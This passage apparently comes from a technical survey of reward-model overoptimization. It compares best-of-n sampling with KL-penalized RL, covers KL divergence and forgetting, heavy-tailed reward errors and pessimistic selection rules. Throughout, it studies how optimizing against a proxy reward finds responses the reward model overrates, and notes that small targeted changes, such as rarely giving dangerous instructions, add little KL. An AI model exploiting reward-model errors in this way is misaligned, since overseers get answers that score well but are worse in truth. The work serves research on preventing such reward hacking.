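True quality does decline in newer trained policies. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories. Their proxies were language models that picked the better of two stories, and a 32-billion-parameter judge provided the gold standard. They used an online form of direct preference optimization, which trains on fresh pairs from the current policy, and did not test PPO or best-of-n. They measured quality in Elo points, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

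Some of the judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on human-written stories, but the policies trained against them usually peaked lower. Those policies also lost an average of 130 Elo points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for policies trained against verdict-only judges. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. This is further evidence that a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't determine how far a policy can be optimized against it before true quality falls.

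The gold judge also gives only verdicts, which may partly explain how the two kinds of judge ranked. A different, much larger model compared a sample of the best stories and chose those from verdict-only training in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split.

Larger proxies helped, as in the 2022 experiment, even when the judge was larger than the policy. Under the reasoning judges, larger policies peaked earlier. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter one at around step 320, and the two smaller ones at about step 460, near the end of training. Gao and colleagues had found that both of their policy sizes peaked at almost the same KL. The two results could be compatible if larger policies now cover more KL per step, but in the 2022 runs the larger policy had moved less than the smaller one after the same number of steps.

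## Why does trained reinforcement learning use more KL than it needs?

In theory, the optimum of KL-penalized RL gains at least as much reward as best-of-n at every KL divergence, but the policies developers train often gain less. Gao and colleagues' PPO runs needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and two other teams that applied both methods to a single reward also found that best-of-n did better.

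### Direct comparisons on the same reward

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained GPT-3 models to answer questions by browsing the web. The models first imitated about 6,000 human demonstrations. The team then fitted a reward model to about 16,000 comparisons and optimized it with best-of-n and with PPO, which included a KL penalty. For the largest, 175-billion-parameter model, people preferred best-of-64 to the imitation model 68% of the time, but preferred the RL model to it only 58% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, these are gains of 0.75 and 0.32 points. Best-of-64 ran the model 64 times per question, and Nakano and colleagues list this extra computation as one possible reason for its lead.

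WebGPT gives another reason, which is that the web is unpredictable, so best-of-n can visit many more sites and judge afterwards which attempt went well. Suppose each attempt allows one search, which returns a useful page half the time whatever the model types. No policy that makes a single attempt can succeed more than 50% of the time, but best-of-2 succeeds 75% of the time. The proof that nothing beats the RL optimum assumes that the policy controls the whole response, so it doesn't cover WebGPT, where part of the record came from the web.

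Nakano and colleagues also point out that their reward model learned mostly from the outputs of imitation models and best-of-n, so it may have been less reliable on the RL model's outputs. RL also needs tuning, which best-of-n does not. Tuning the baseline imitation model also closed much of the gap the team first saw between it and RL.

Applying best-of-n to the RL model brought little benefit over best-of-n alone. Both methods exploit the same reward model, and RL makes the model's answers less varied, so best-of-n has less to choose from. Aminian and colleagues note that Meta's developers combined sampling and training in another way for Llama 2 (2023), by fine-tuning the model on best-of-n outputs.

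Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, tested reward per nat more cleanly. They optimized a small PaLM 2 model for response length, using the logarithm of the token count as the reward. This measures length exactly, so overoptimization can't explain a difference between the methods. They trained policies with PPO and two methods based on preference pairs, varying the penalty strength and learning rate, and compared policies with a KL below 10 nats. Best-of-n still gained more length per nat than PPO. Its true advantage may have been larger, because they calculated its KL with the standard formula, which gives an upper bound. Best-of-n also did better when the reward was for helpfulness and harmlessness and a larger PaLM 2 model judged the responses.

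Mudgal and colleagues attribute this to Yang and colleagues' proof that best-of-n is nearly optimal. That proof can explain why best-of-n comes close to the reward-KL frontier, but not why PPO falls short of it.

The paper's own method, controlled decoding, does not change π_ref's weights. It trains a second network, the prefix scorer, to predict the reward an unfinished response will get if π_ref completes it. Blockwise best-of-n then uses the scorer to choose each block from n continuations. With length as the reward, choosing among 6 continuations per block gave about the same reward and KL as best-of-50. By the formula, a choice among 6 uses up to 0.96 nats and a choice among 50 uses up to 2.93, so about three blocks can use as much KL as one choice among 50 complete responses.

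One can also apply the scorer to every token, by multiplying each token's probability by exp(predicted reward/β). When optimizing for length, this version gained more per nat of KL than PPO and the other two trained methods. It trades off reward and KL much as penalized RL does but leaves π_ref's weights unchanged, so some of PPO's extra KL may come from the weight updates. The evidence is mixed, however, because on helpfulness and harmlessness the token-by-token version was little better than the trained policies.

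### KL that gains no reward

The KL divergence of any policy splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}\big(P_\pi(r) \,\|\, P_{\text{ref}}(r)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{r \sim P_\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid r) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid r)\big)\Big]$$

Here P(r) is the probability that a policy's response gets reward r, and π(y|r) is the policy's distribution over the responses that share that reward. The first part of the KL comes from producing high rewards more often. The second comes from changing the proportions among equally scored responses, which does not increase the reward. This second part is zero for best-of-n and for the RL optimum, but nothing in ordinary training keeps it at zero.

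Even noiseless training can waste KL in this way. Suppose a prompt has two correct responses, A and B, with probabilities of 30% and 10% under π_ref, and one wrong response with 60%. Give each response its own adjustable score, and let the probabilities be proportional to the exponentials of the scores. The exact policy gradient changes the score of response y at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

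where r̄ is the policy's current average reward. Exponential tilting would need the rate r(y) − r̄, without the factor π(y). Because of that factor, the gradient raises common correct responses faster than rare ones.

| Policy that is correct 99% of the time | A | B | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact policy gradient | 95% | 4% | 1.02 |
| RL optimum | 74% | 25% | 0.86 |

Training has raised the ratio of A to B from 3:1 to 24:1. All of the extra 0.16 nats comes from the second part of the formula.

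A real model has far more room for such changes, because small shifts add up over the many tokens in a response. An average drift of 0.01 nats per token over 300 tokens comes to 3 nats, almost as much as best-of-64 uses. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) tests whether small shifts gain enough reward to justify the KL they use in a policy trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). In one experiment, the trained policy writes only the first tokens and the reference policy writes the rest. In another, the trained policy chooses a token only where its KL divergence from the reference policy exceeds a threshold. Both methods improved the trade-off between reward and KL, so much of the drift they removed had gained little reward. PPO may drift differently because, unlike PPO, DPO learns directly from preference pairs.

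Weight updates can move a model far from π_ref even when the target policy is close to it. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, sampled five responses per prompt from an initial model, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned the model on them for two epochs. With a pass-or-fail reward, π_ref restricted to correct responses has the lowest KL divergence of any policy that always passes, so this training data came from a nearby target. But when they trained a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters to follow instructions this way, it ended with a KL of 52.4. The same model trained with GRPO ended at 2.6. (Both values measure KL(π_ref‖π), the opposite direction to the one used so far.) So RL can use less KL than other ways of changing the weights, even where it uses more than best-of-n.

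### A missing penalty, short training and shared weights

Most of Gao and colleagues' runs used PPO without a KL penalty, which doesn't optimize for the reward-KL frontier. Adding a penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL. But Nakano's and Mudgal's teams both trained with a penalty, and Mudgal's team tried several strengths, so a missing penalty can't be the whole explanation.

A KL penalty may matter less for pass-or-fail rewards. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, under idealized conditions, policy gradient without a penalty converges to the perfect policy closest to the starting point. In the proof, each update first restricts the current policy to correct responses, then finds the representable policy nearest to the result. The example with A and B shows that ordinary gradient steps can end up at a different policy. The closest perfect policy in that example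 would keep the 3-to-1 ratio between A and B and use 0.92 nats of KL.

Unfinished training could also leave a policy below the frontier. Mudgal and colleagues trained for only half an epoch on length and one epoch on helpfulness and harmlessness, so their PPO policies may have been far from the optimum of the penalized objective. A small experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues suggests that longer training would not always bring a policy to the frontier. Their network had to answer with any even digit when shown a handwritten even digit, and any odd digit when shown an odd one. Many policies do this perfectly, and one can calculate which of them is closest to the original network. The team trained one copy of the network with RL to convergence and another on labels from that closest policy, and the second copy forgot less of an earlier task than the first. Since forgetting followed KL almost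 exactly in this experiment, the converged RL policy had probably moved farther than necessary.

Sharing one set of weights across all prompts may also waste KL, because an update that helps on one prompt can cause useless changes on another. Controlled decoding offers an indirect test, because its prefix scorer also uses one set of weights for all prompts. Blockwise best-of-n with this scorer matched ordinary best-of-n when the reward was response length, but not when it was helpfulness and harmlessness. In the second case, the scorer agreed with human preferences 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the full reward model. Sharing weights is therefore not a problem when the reward is easy to predict, but it may be one when the network has to generalize from noisy judgments. Training a separate policy for each prompt would directly test whether sharing weights wastes KL.

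Noisy KL estimates probably also contribute to the excess KL, as Amini and colleagues' experiment suggests, but this noise can't affect runs without a KL penalty.

Movement that gains no reward is the best supported of these explanations. It occurs with exact gradients, and it would remain under a KL penalty if training stopped before the penalty had removed it. The published comparisons don't show how much of PPO's extra KL it accounts for.

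### Does KL predict what a model forgets?

The gap in KL matters mainly if the extra KL does harm. The main argument for using KL as a common measure is that it tracks the loss of other abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned dozens of Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. They trained some with GRPO, using a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty, and others with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce given responses. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks. As accuracy on the new task rose, the RL models' scores on these benchmarks barely changed, while the supervised models' scores fell.

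The amount of forgetting depended on KL(π_ref‖π), averaged over prompts from the new task. In the digit experiment, a quadratic curve in this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting for RL and supervised training alike. KL in the opposite direction, KL(π‖π_ref), explained 93%, and the size of the weight changes explained at most 58%. For the language models, a quadratic curve in KL(π_ref‖π) explained 71%. A supervised model trained on the RL model's outputs matched the RL model's trade-off between learning and forgetting, which suggests that the learned distribution matters more than the algorithm.

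*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models already trained on human preferences. During later fine-tuning, their safety and helpfulness rewards both fell as the per-token KL from the model before fine-tuning grew.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker relation. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL(π_ref‖π) and lost accuracy was 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation. The table gives their results for a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each cell shows the average loss on other tasks in percentage points, followed by the KL.

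| Training method | Instruction following | General knowledge | Arithmetic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on its own correct responses | 3.0 (KL 25.0) | 14.0 (KL 3.0) | 19.5 (KL 896.1) |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's responses | 6.2 (KL 47.8) | 11.9 (KL 9.2) | 29.5 (KL 846.6) |
| GRPO | 0.6 (KL 1.5) | 0.5 (KL 0.4) | 0.9 (KL 34.9) |

Within each column, GRPO has the lowest KL and forgets least. But KL is a poor guide to forgetting when the training tasks differ. GRPO on arithmetic puzzles reached a KL of 34.9 and lost less than 1 point, while fine-tuning on general knowledge reached a KL of only 3.0 and lost 14 points. Even within the general-knowledge column, the supervised method with the higher KL forgot less.

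Chen and colleagues attribute RL's limited forgetting to its use of fresh responses from the current model. Removing the KL penalty changed little, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. REINFORCE, which lacks GRPO's way of weighting responses, learned less than GRPO but forgot about as little in most tests. Supervised training also caused only mild forgetting or none when the model generated new training responses at the start of each epoch. Shenfeld and colleagues reached the same view by testing whether the use of incorrect responses mattered. REINFORCE behaved like GRPO even when it ignored incorrect responses, while an offline method that used them behaved like supervised training.

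Other work supports parts of this account and limits others:

- *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) also found no large drop in performance when GRPO had no KL penalty.
- In models that control robots, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that RL on fresh data didn't prevent forgetting by itself. It also took a large pretrained model and low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small set of added weights.
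- *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared the internal circuits of a Qwen 2.5 model after RL and after supervised training. RL preserved more of the original circuits but learned the new task more slowly, and the paper argues that KL in the outputs doesn't fully predict forgetting.

The square-root ceiling on reward gains limits losses equally. In Aminian and colleagues' version, a change of policy can move the average of a score between 0 and 1 by at most √(KL/2). At 0.02 nats, the average score on an old ability can fall by at most 10 percentage points. At 1.20 nats, the value for best-of-8, the limit is 77 points, and above 2 nats it exceeds 100 points, so it no longer constrains the loss. The KL must also be measured on prompts that test the old ability, which helps explain why the choice of prompts matters. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*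 (2026) proves a related bound and notes that limiting KL on the new task protects an old one only if the two sets of data are similar enough.

### Equal KL, different consequences

The link between KL and forgetting is a reason to compare training methods by KL, but it hardly applies to best-of-n, which changes no weights. In the KL direction that Shenfeld and colleagues use, best-of-64 is about 59 nats from π_ref, yet a developer who stops selecting gets the original model back. Selection can still do damage while it is running. For example, a reward for length would favor rambling answers wherever the developer applied it. But selecting for length on one task can't weaken the model's arithmetic on another, whereas a weight update can.

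KL also measures the size of a change in output probabilities regardless of what the change does. If a model starts opening every answer with a greeting that it used to give 1% of the time, and otherwise writes as before, the change adds 4.6 nats and does no harm. If instead, on one prompt in a thousand, it always gives dangerous instructions that π_ref produced once in a million tries, the change adds 13.8 nats on the affected prompt but only 0.014 nats on average. Gao and colleagues point out that very small, well-aimed changes to a policy can greatly alter its behavior while adding little KL. They still think KL works well for tracking a single method over the course of optimization.

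### What remains under other measures

PPO uses more KL than best-of-n, but this doesn't show that best-of-n gives better answers. When Gao's and Stiennon's teams compared the two methods at equal proxy reward rather than equal KL, the results were much closer.

Which method has the higher win rate depends on how much computation each gets. Best-of-64 beat RL in WebGPT, but Nakano and colleagues found RL somewhat useful when less computation was available at answer time. They also found that drawing extra samples was usually an efficient use of that computation, up to a point. They chose 4, 16 and 64 samples for their small, medium and large models, respectively.

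Best-of-n retains other abilities better than RL because it leaves the original model unchanged, but RL came close in Chen and colleagues' tests. With models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, GRPO reduced average performance on other tasks by at most 3.4 percentage points, while supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's responses reduced it by between 5.6 and 38.5. RL's extra KL did little harm to other abilities in those runs, which used verifiable rewards. But with a learned reward model, the same drift could lead the policy to responses that the reward model scores wrongly, and the tests of forgetting would not detect this.

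## When do more samples make the answer worse, and can that be prevented?

Best-of-n returns the response that the reward model scores highest, so every extra sample is another chance to find a response that the reward model badly overrates. One such error is enough to produce the rise and fall in true quality that Gao and colleagues measured.

### One rare error

Suppose π_ref gives one bad response to a prompt once in 1,000 draws on average, and the reward model wrongly scores it above every other response. Best-of-n returns this response whenever it appears among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 1% at n = 10 and 63% at n = 1,000.

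Suppose the reward model is right about all other responses, whose true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the bad response has a quality of 0. When the bad response doesn't appear, the best of n draws has an average quality of n/(n + 1), so the overall average is 0.999ⁿ · n/(n + 1).

| n | Chance of returning the bad response | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.90 |
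| 31 | 3.1% | 0.94 (peak) |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 0.00 |

Best-of-n does worse than a single draw once n exceeds about 690. If the bad response has probability p, quality peaks near n = 1/√p, so making that response 100 times rarer raises the best n only 10-fold.

An ordinary accuracy test would hardly detect the error. The reward model misranks a pair of responses only when exactly one of them is the bad one, which happens in 0.2% of random pairs. A reward model that ranks 99.8% of pairs correctly can therefore still make best-of-1,000 pick the bad response.

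### Noise that slows progress and noise that cancels it

Reward models are slightly wrong about almost every response, so how often very large errors occur matters more than any single error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Many financial returns are heavy-tailed. Distributions that are not, such as the bell curve, are called light-tailed.

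Light-tailed error that is independent of quality only slows improvement. In the earlier example with normal noise as large as the variation in quality, half of the apparent gain was noise at every n, but true quality kept rising. Heavy-tailed error can cancel the gain entirely. Kwa and colleagues consider a selector that keeps responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. Best-of-n is roughly this selector with the threshold set at the top 1/n of responses. Suppose the error is independent of quality. If its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the average true quality of the kept responses falls back to π_ref's average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential, and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without bound.

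Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1. I calculate that average true quality is about 1.3 for the top tenth of responses by proxy reward, 0.7 for the top hundredth, 0.3 for the top thousandth and 0.03 for the top millionth. Nearly all responses with such extreme scores have ordinary quality and a huge error, because huge errors are much more common than exceptional quality.

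For RL, a heavy tail removes the square-root ceiling on proxy reward. If the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, a policy can return responses scoring above 1,000 one time in a hundred and otherwise behave like π_ref. This raises its average proxy reward by more than 10 with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. Returning responses that score above 100,000 one time in 10,000 also gains more than 10, but needs only 0.0024 nats. With an exponential tail, a gain of 10 requires at least 7.6 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with a heavy tail, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If true quality is light-tailed, such policies are no better than π_ref in the limit.

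The formula for the RL optimum also breaks down. Its normalizing constant is the average of exp(r/β) over reference responses, and for a heavy-tailed reward this average is infinite at every β. The penalized objective then has no maximum, however strong the penalty. (A real model with a length limit has finitely many possible responses, so this applies only approximately, when scores look heavy-tailed over the range that optimization can reach.)

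These results show that harmful policies exist near π_ref, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL would both grow during training, in which case true quality might rise too. They are more worried about setups that hold KL at a fixed target, because making rare errors more severe could then raise the proxy reward with less KL than improving quality would. A bounded reward prevents the problem for RL. It doesn't help best-of-n, because squashing the scores leaves their order unchanged.

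The team also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model, the larger model's scores looked roughly normally distributed. Its scores on random tokens were harder to classify. The team then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that returned the best of these 1% of the time would need about 13 nats of KL divergence to gain less than 0.03 points of reward. This is evidence that the models' scores don't have very heavy tails, although a stronger search might find higher scores.

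Light tails alone don't explain why true quality falls in practice. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, quality follows a bell curve, and the reward model is exact except on responses within one standard deviation of the average, where it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality and have light tails, but the highest scores still go to middling responses with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues state that average quality returns to 0 under extreme selection. The correct limit is 1, because responses near the upper edge of the noisy range need smaller errors to reach a given score, but selection still never reaches the best responses.

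### Is tuned best-of-n as good as any method?

If too many samples make the answer worse, a developer can choose an n near the point where answer quality peaks. Two theoretical papers, both co-authored by Adam Block, differ on whether best-of-n with the right n is as good as any other method that uses the same reward model.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume that the reward model's average squared error over reference responses is ε². They measure regret, which is the average true reward of some good comparison policy minus that of the method. Their bound for best-of-n, up to a constant factor and for large enough n, is

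$$\text{regret} \;\lesssim\; \frac{R\,C\,\log(R/\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

R is the largest possible reward. C is the coverage quantity from the discussion of soft best-of-n, the average factor by which the comparison policy raises the probability of the responses it returns. The term with 1/n is the loss from not drawing a good enough response, and the term ε√n is the loss from overoptimization. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely, so the average squared error over the returned responses is at most n·ε², which leads to the ε√n term. The worst case at a given n is an error that turns up about once in n draws, since a more common error would have to be smaller to give the same ε.

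Balancing the two terms makes regret proportional to ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't do better than this in the worst case, even with the ideal n. The lowest worst-case regret that any method can achieve is proportional to ε√C. With ε = 0.01 and C = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-n's regret is about 0.046, compared with a lower limit of 0.01.

However, tuned best-of-n comes within a logarithmic factor of the limit when the largest ratio by which the comparison policy raises any response's probability is about as small as the average ratio. This holds for pass-or-fail rewards, where a perfect policy can raise the probability of every correct response by the same ratio.

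Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, start from different assumptions. They assume that the reward model rarely misranks two reference responses. Write δ for the fraction of pairs it gets wrong, with a tie in only one of the two rewards counting as half an error. They measure success by win rate against π_ref, and their bound is

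$$\text{win-rate regret} \;\lesssim\; n\,\delta\,\log(1/\delta) + E_K, \qquad K = \frac{n}{\log(1/\delta)}$$

E_K is the total, over all responses, of the comparison policy's probability in excess of K times π_ref's. It is zero if the comparison policy never makes a response more than K times as likely as π_ref does. The other term again comes from the cap, because best-of-n makes each response at most n times as likely as π_ref does and so can produce at most n times as many misrankings. Sriraman and Block also prove that no method can guarantee a regret much below the minimum of Kδ + E_K over K. Tuned best-of-n matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor, so it is essentially optimal by this measure.

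| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Error assumed to be small | Squared difference between proxy and true reward | Fraction of pairs misranked |
| Measure of success | Average true reward | Win rate against π_ref |
| Measure of coverage | Average increase in probability | Probability above K times π_ref's |
| Doubling every proxy score | Changes the error | Changes nothing |
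| Tuned best-of-n | Can fall well short of the limit | Reaches the limit up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-n with n too large | Gets worse | Gets worse |

The two theorems don't contradict each other, because neither assumption about the reward model implies the other. Doubling every score leaves all rankings correct but can create a large squared error. When responses are nearly equal, a little noise in their scores changes their order while adding only a small squared error.

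The choice between average reward and win rate matters even more. The worst cases for best-of-n under average reward involve rare responses with very high true rewards, and missing them barely lowers the win rate. For example, one response might be better than 99% of reference responses and have a true reward of 0.5, while another is better than 99.9% and has a true reward of 1. Returning the first instead of the second halves the reward but lowers the win rate by only 0.9 percentage points.

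With pass-or-fail rewards, the two measures coincide because the win rate is 50% plus half the gain in accuracy. The results also agree in this case, as both papers find tuned best-of-n close to optimal.

Sriraman and Block argue that their assumptions are closer to practice, since developers train and test most reward models on pairs of responses. The argument is convincing for ordinary chat, where nobody observes a numerical true reward. It is less convincing when a few responses are much worse than the rest, because a dangerous answer and a slightly clumsy one each count as one lost comparison in the win rate.

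### Selection rules that limit the damage

Both papers observe that increasing n in best-of-n finds better responses but also weakens the protection against errors. Each paper proposes a selector with a separate setting for that protection, so a developer can increase n without removing it.

Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a penalty on χ² divergence, which is half the average squared difference between 1 and the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. The policy with the best trade-off between proxy reward and this penalty is

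$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{r(x,y) - \tau}{\gamma}\right)$$

where γ is the weight of the penalty and τ is the cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Above the cutoff, a response's probability grows linearly with its score, rather than exponentially as in the KL-penalized optimum. The selector, called InferenceTimePessimism, works as follows:

1. Draw n responses and score them.
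2. Find the cutoff at which the weights max(0, (r − τ)/γ) average 1 over the draws.
3. Go through a batch of responses, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

InferenceTimePessimism needs roughly R/γ draws, up to a logarithmic factor. The same accept-or-reject procedure can take about e^(R/β) draws for the KL-penalized optimum. With R = 1 and both penalties set to 0.05, that is 20 draws compared with 485 million. With the best γ, its regret is within a constant factor of the lower limit for any method. The guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows, although actual performance can fall if it starts above the guaranteed level.

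Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule, which draws n responses and returns one at random from the top n/K. With K = 10 and n = 1,000, it picks one of the 100 highest-scoring responses. Once n is large, no response becomes more than about K times as likely, and increasing n further only makes the cutoff more accurate. The win-rate regret is at most a constant times E_K + Kδ + 1/n, so the part of the bound that depends on n shrinks as n grows. They also prove that InferenceTimePessimism can be worse than their rule by any factor in win-rate regret. Their paper contains no experiments.

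Soft best-of-n, which favors higher scores without always picking the highest, also limits errors if β stays fixed. With rewards between 0 and 1, it raises a response's probability by a factor of at most nE/(n + E − 1), where E = e^(1/β), and this never exceeds n or E. Aminian and colleagues bound the regret of soft best-of-n and conclude from theory and experiments that the smoothing reduces overoptimization, especially when the proxy reward is poor.

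The table applies these rules to the rare-error example. Every row except best-of-31 shows the limit for unlimited draws. In the last two columns, the reward model scores the bad response 2 instead of 1, while all other scores stay between 0 and 1.

| Method | Returns the bad response (score 1) | Average quality | Returns the bad response (score 2) | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-31 | 3.1% | 0.94 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
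| Best-of-n | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Random choice from the top tenth | 1.0% | 0.94 | 1.0% | 0.94 |
| χ² selection, γ = 0.02 | 1.0% | 0.92 | 6.0% | 0.88 |
| Soft best-of-n, β = 0.05 | 2.0% | 0.93 | almost 100% | almost 0 |

The size of the error doesn't affect rules based on ranks. Under the χ² rule, the bad response's probability rises only in proportion to its score. Soft best-of-n protects against the moderate error but fails on the large one. The last row for soft best-of-n also describes the exact optimum of KL-penalized RL, which soft best-of-n approaches as n grows.

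Khalaf and colleagues' best-of-Poisson, which randomizes the number of draws, still needs a limit. At an average of 1,000 draws, it returns the bad response 63% of the time, just as best-of-1,000 does. Khalaf and colleagues show that true reward typically rises and then falls under a broad class of selection methods, including this one. They therefore add an algorithm, HedgeTune, that looks for the setting at which true reward peaks. Using it requires some way of measuring true reward.

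### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar responses

All these rules treat two responses with the same score alike, even if one score is much less reliable than the other. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower each response's score according to how unfamiliar the response looks. They train a small network on typical responses to predict the reward model's internal features. The selector subtracts a multiple of this network's prediction error from the reward of each new response and returns the response with the highest result. The idea is that the network predicts poorly on unfamiliar text, where the reward model is also more likely to be wrong.

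They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model. They trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The table shows percent accuracy at the best n, then at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
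| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and also raised the peak. Yu and colleagues describe the improvement as monotonic, but accuracy still fell 1.5 points from its peak. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward worked best, so the reward model was mostly adding errors. The penalty also favors responses in the requested format, which may explain part of its success. In one of the paper's examples, a long, wrong answer without the required final line ranks first among 1,000 responses under the reward model, and the penalty moves it to 996th.

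A predictor that reproduced the reward model's features more accurately did not select better answers, apparently because it also predicted unfamiliar text well. Predicting the features of a random network, an established technique for finding unfamiliar inputs, did not raise peak accuracy. The paper also proves that the penalty improves on best-of-n in a simplified setting with linear rewards and strong assumptions about the predictor. The method can catch an error only if the overrated response looks unusual, so it would miss a familiar-looking answer with a wrong step that the reward model overlooks.

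### What the experiments say about tuning

Huang and colleagues tested the χ² selector on mathematics and chemistry questions, with several models and four reward models. With the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-Mini and the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% relative to a single draw, while the χ² selector raised it by 0.9%. With Mistral 7B and the largest reward model, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 64%, compared with 53% for the χ² selector.

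These comparisons give the χ² selector an advantage, because they use its best γ but a fixed, very large n for best-of-n. The paper's appendix reports that best-of-n with a well-chosen n performs about as well. Both theories predict this, since all these tasks have pass-or-fail rewards. The experiments therefore support using the χ² selector to protect against a badly chosen n, but they don't test the case in which it should beat tuned best-of-n. Testing that would require graded true rewards, such as scores for the quality of a proof as well as its final answer.

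However, choosing n well is difficult because the ideal n depends on the reward model's errors and on π_ref's coverage. Both differ between prompts, and a developer usually knows neither. The other selectors also need tuning, but their protection doesn't depend on choosing n well.

### The same safeguards in RL

Early stopping is RL's closest counterpart to using a smaller n. It means keeping a version of the policy from before true quality declines. Like choosing n, it requires a way to measure true quality. It also sets one stopping point for all prompts, although answers to some prompts may already be getting worse while others are still improving.

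A KL penalty had the same effect on true quality as early stopping in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Huang and colleagues point to an earlier proof that the KL-penalized optimum can fail to achieve the best possible regret, whatever the value of β. The penalty is weak because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the factor by which a response's probability increases, so a huge increase on a rare response adds little to the penalty. For example, a policy that returns a one-in-a-million response 1% of the time and otherwise follows π_ref has a KL divergence of 0.08 nats, less than half that of best-of-2.

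A χ² penalty is far larger for the same change. That policy's χ² divergence is about 50, compared with 0.17 for best-of-2, and best-of-n reaches 50 only when n is about 200. The χ² penalty matches the possible harm more closely, because the average error over a policy's responses is at most ε√(1 + 2χ²). According to Huang and colleagues, χPO, a 2024 method that trains on preference pairs with this kind of penalty, achieves the best possible regret up to a constant. The guarantee assumes that optimization succeeds, and a real network may fall short of that.

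The biggest difference between the safeguards is that overoptimization is easier to undo with best-of-n than with reinforcement learning. With best-of-n, a developer who has set n too high can lower it at the next query, or choose a different n for each kind of prompt. With reinforcement learning, the developer has to restore a saved checkpoint or retrain the policy. Correcting the reward model also improves best-of-n immediately, while a policy trained on the old scores keeps the behavior it learned from them.

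## How can a model be trained to imitate best-of-n?

Best-of-n requires n generations for every query. Drawing the responses in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total compute. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat models, which use extra compute on each answer, often rely on related techniques. Best-of-n distillation aims to train a model whose single response has the same distribution as the best of n responses, so that the developer does the search only once, during training.

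A model trained to imitate best-of-n saves n − 1 generations per query. Training therefore saves compute overall once the number of queries exceeds the one-off compute for training and its data, measured in generations, divided by n − 1. For example, Gui and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on three A100 GPUs for about three hours, or 9 GPU-hours. If one GPU generates 10 responses per second, this is equivalent to 324,000 generations. Generating 8 responses to each of 106,754 prompts for the training data adds about 854,000 more. Dividing the total of 1.18 million by 7 gives a break-even point of about 168,000 queries.

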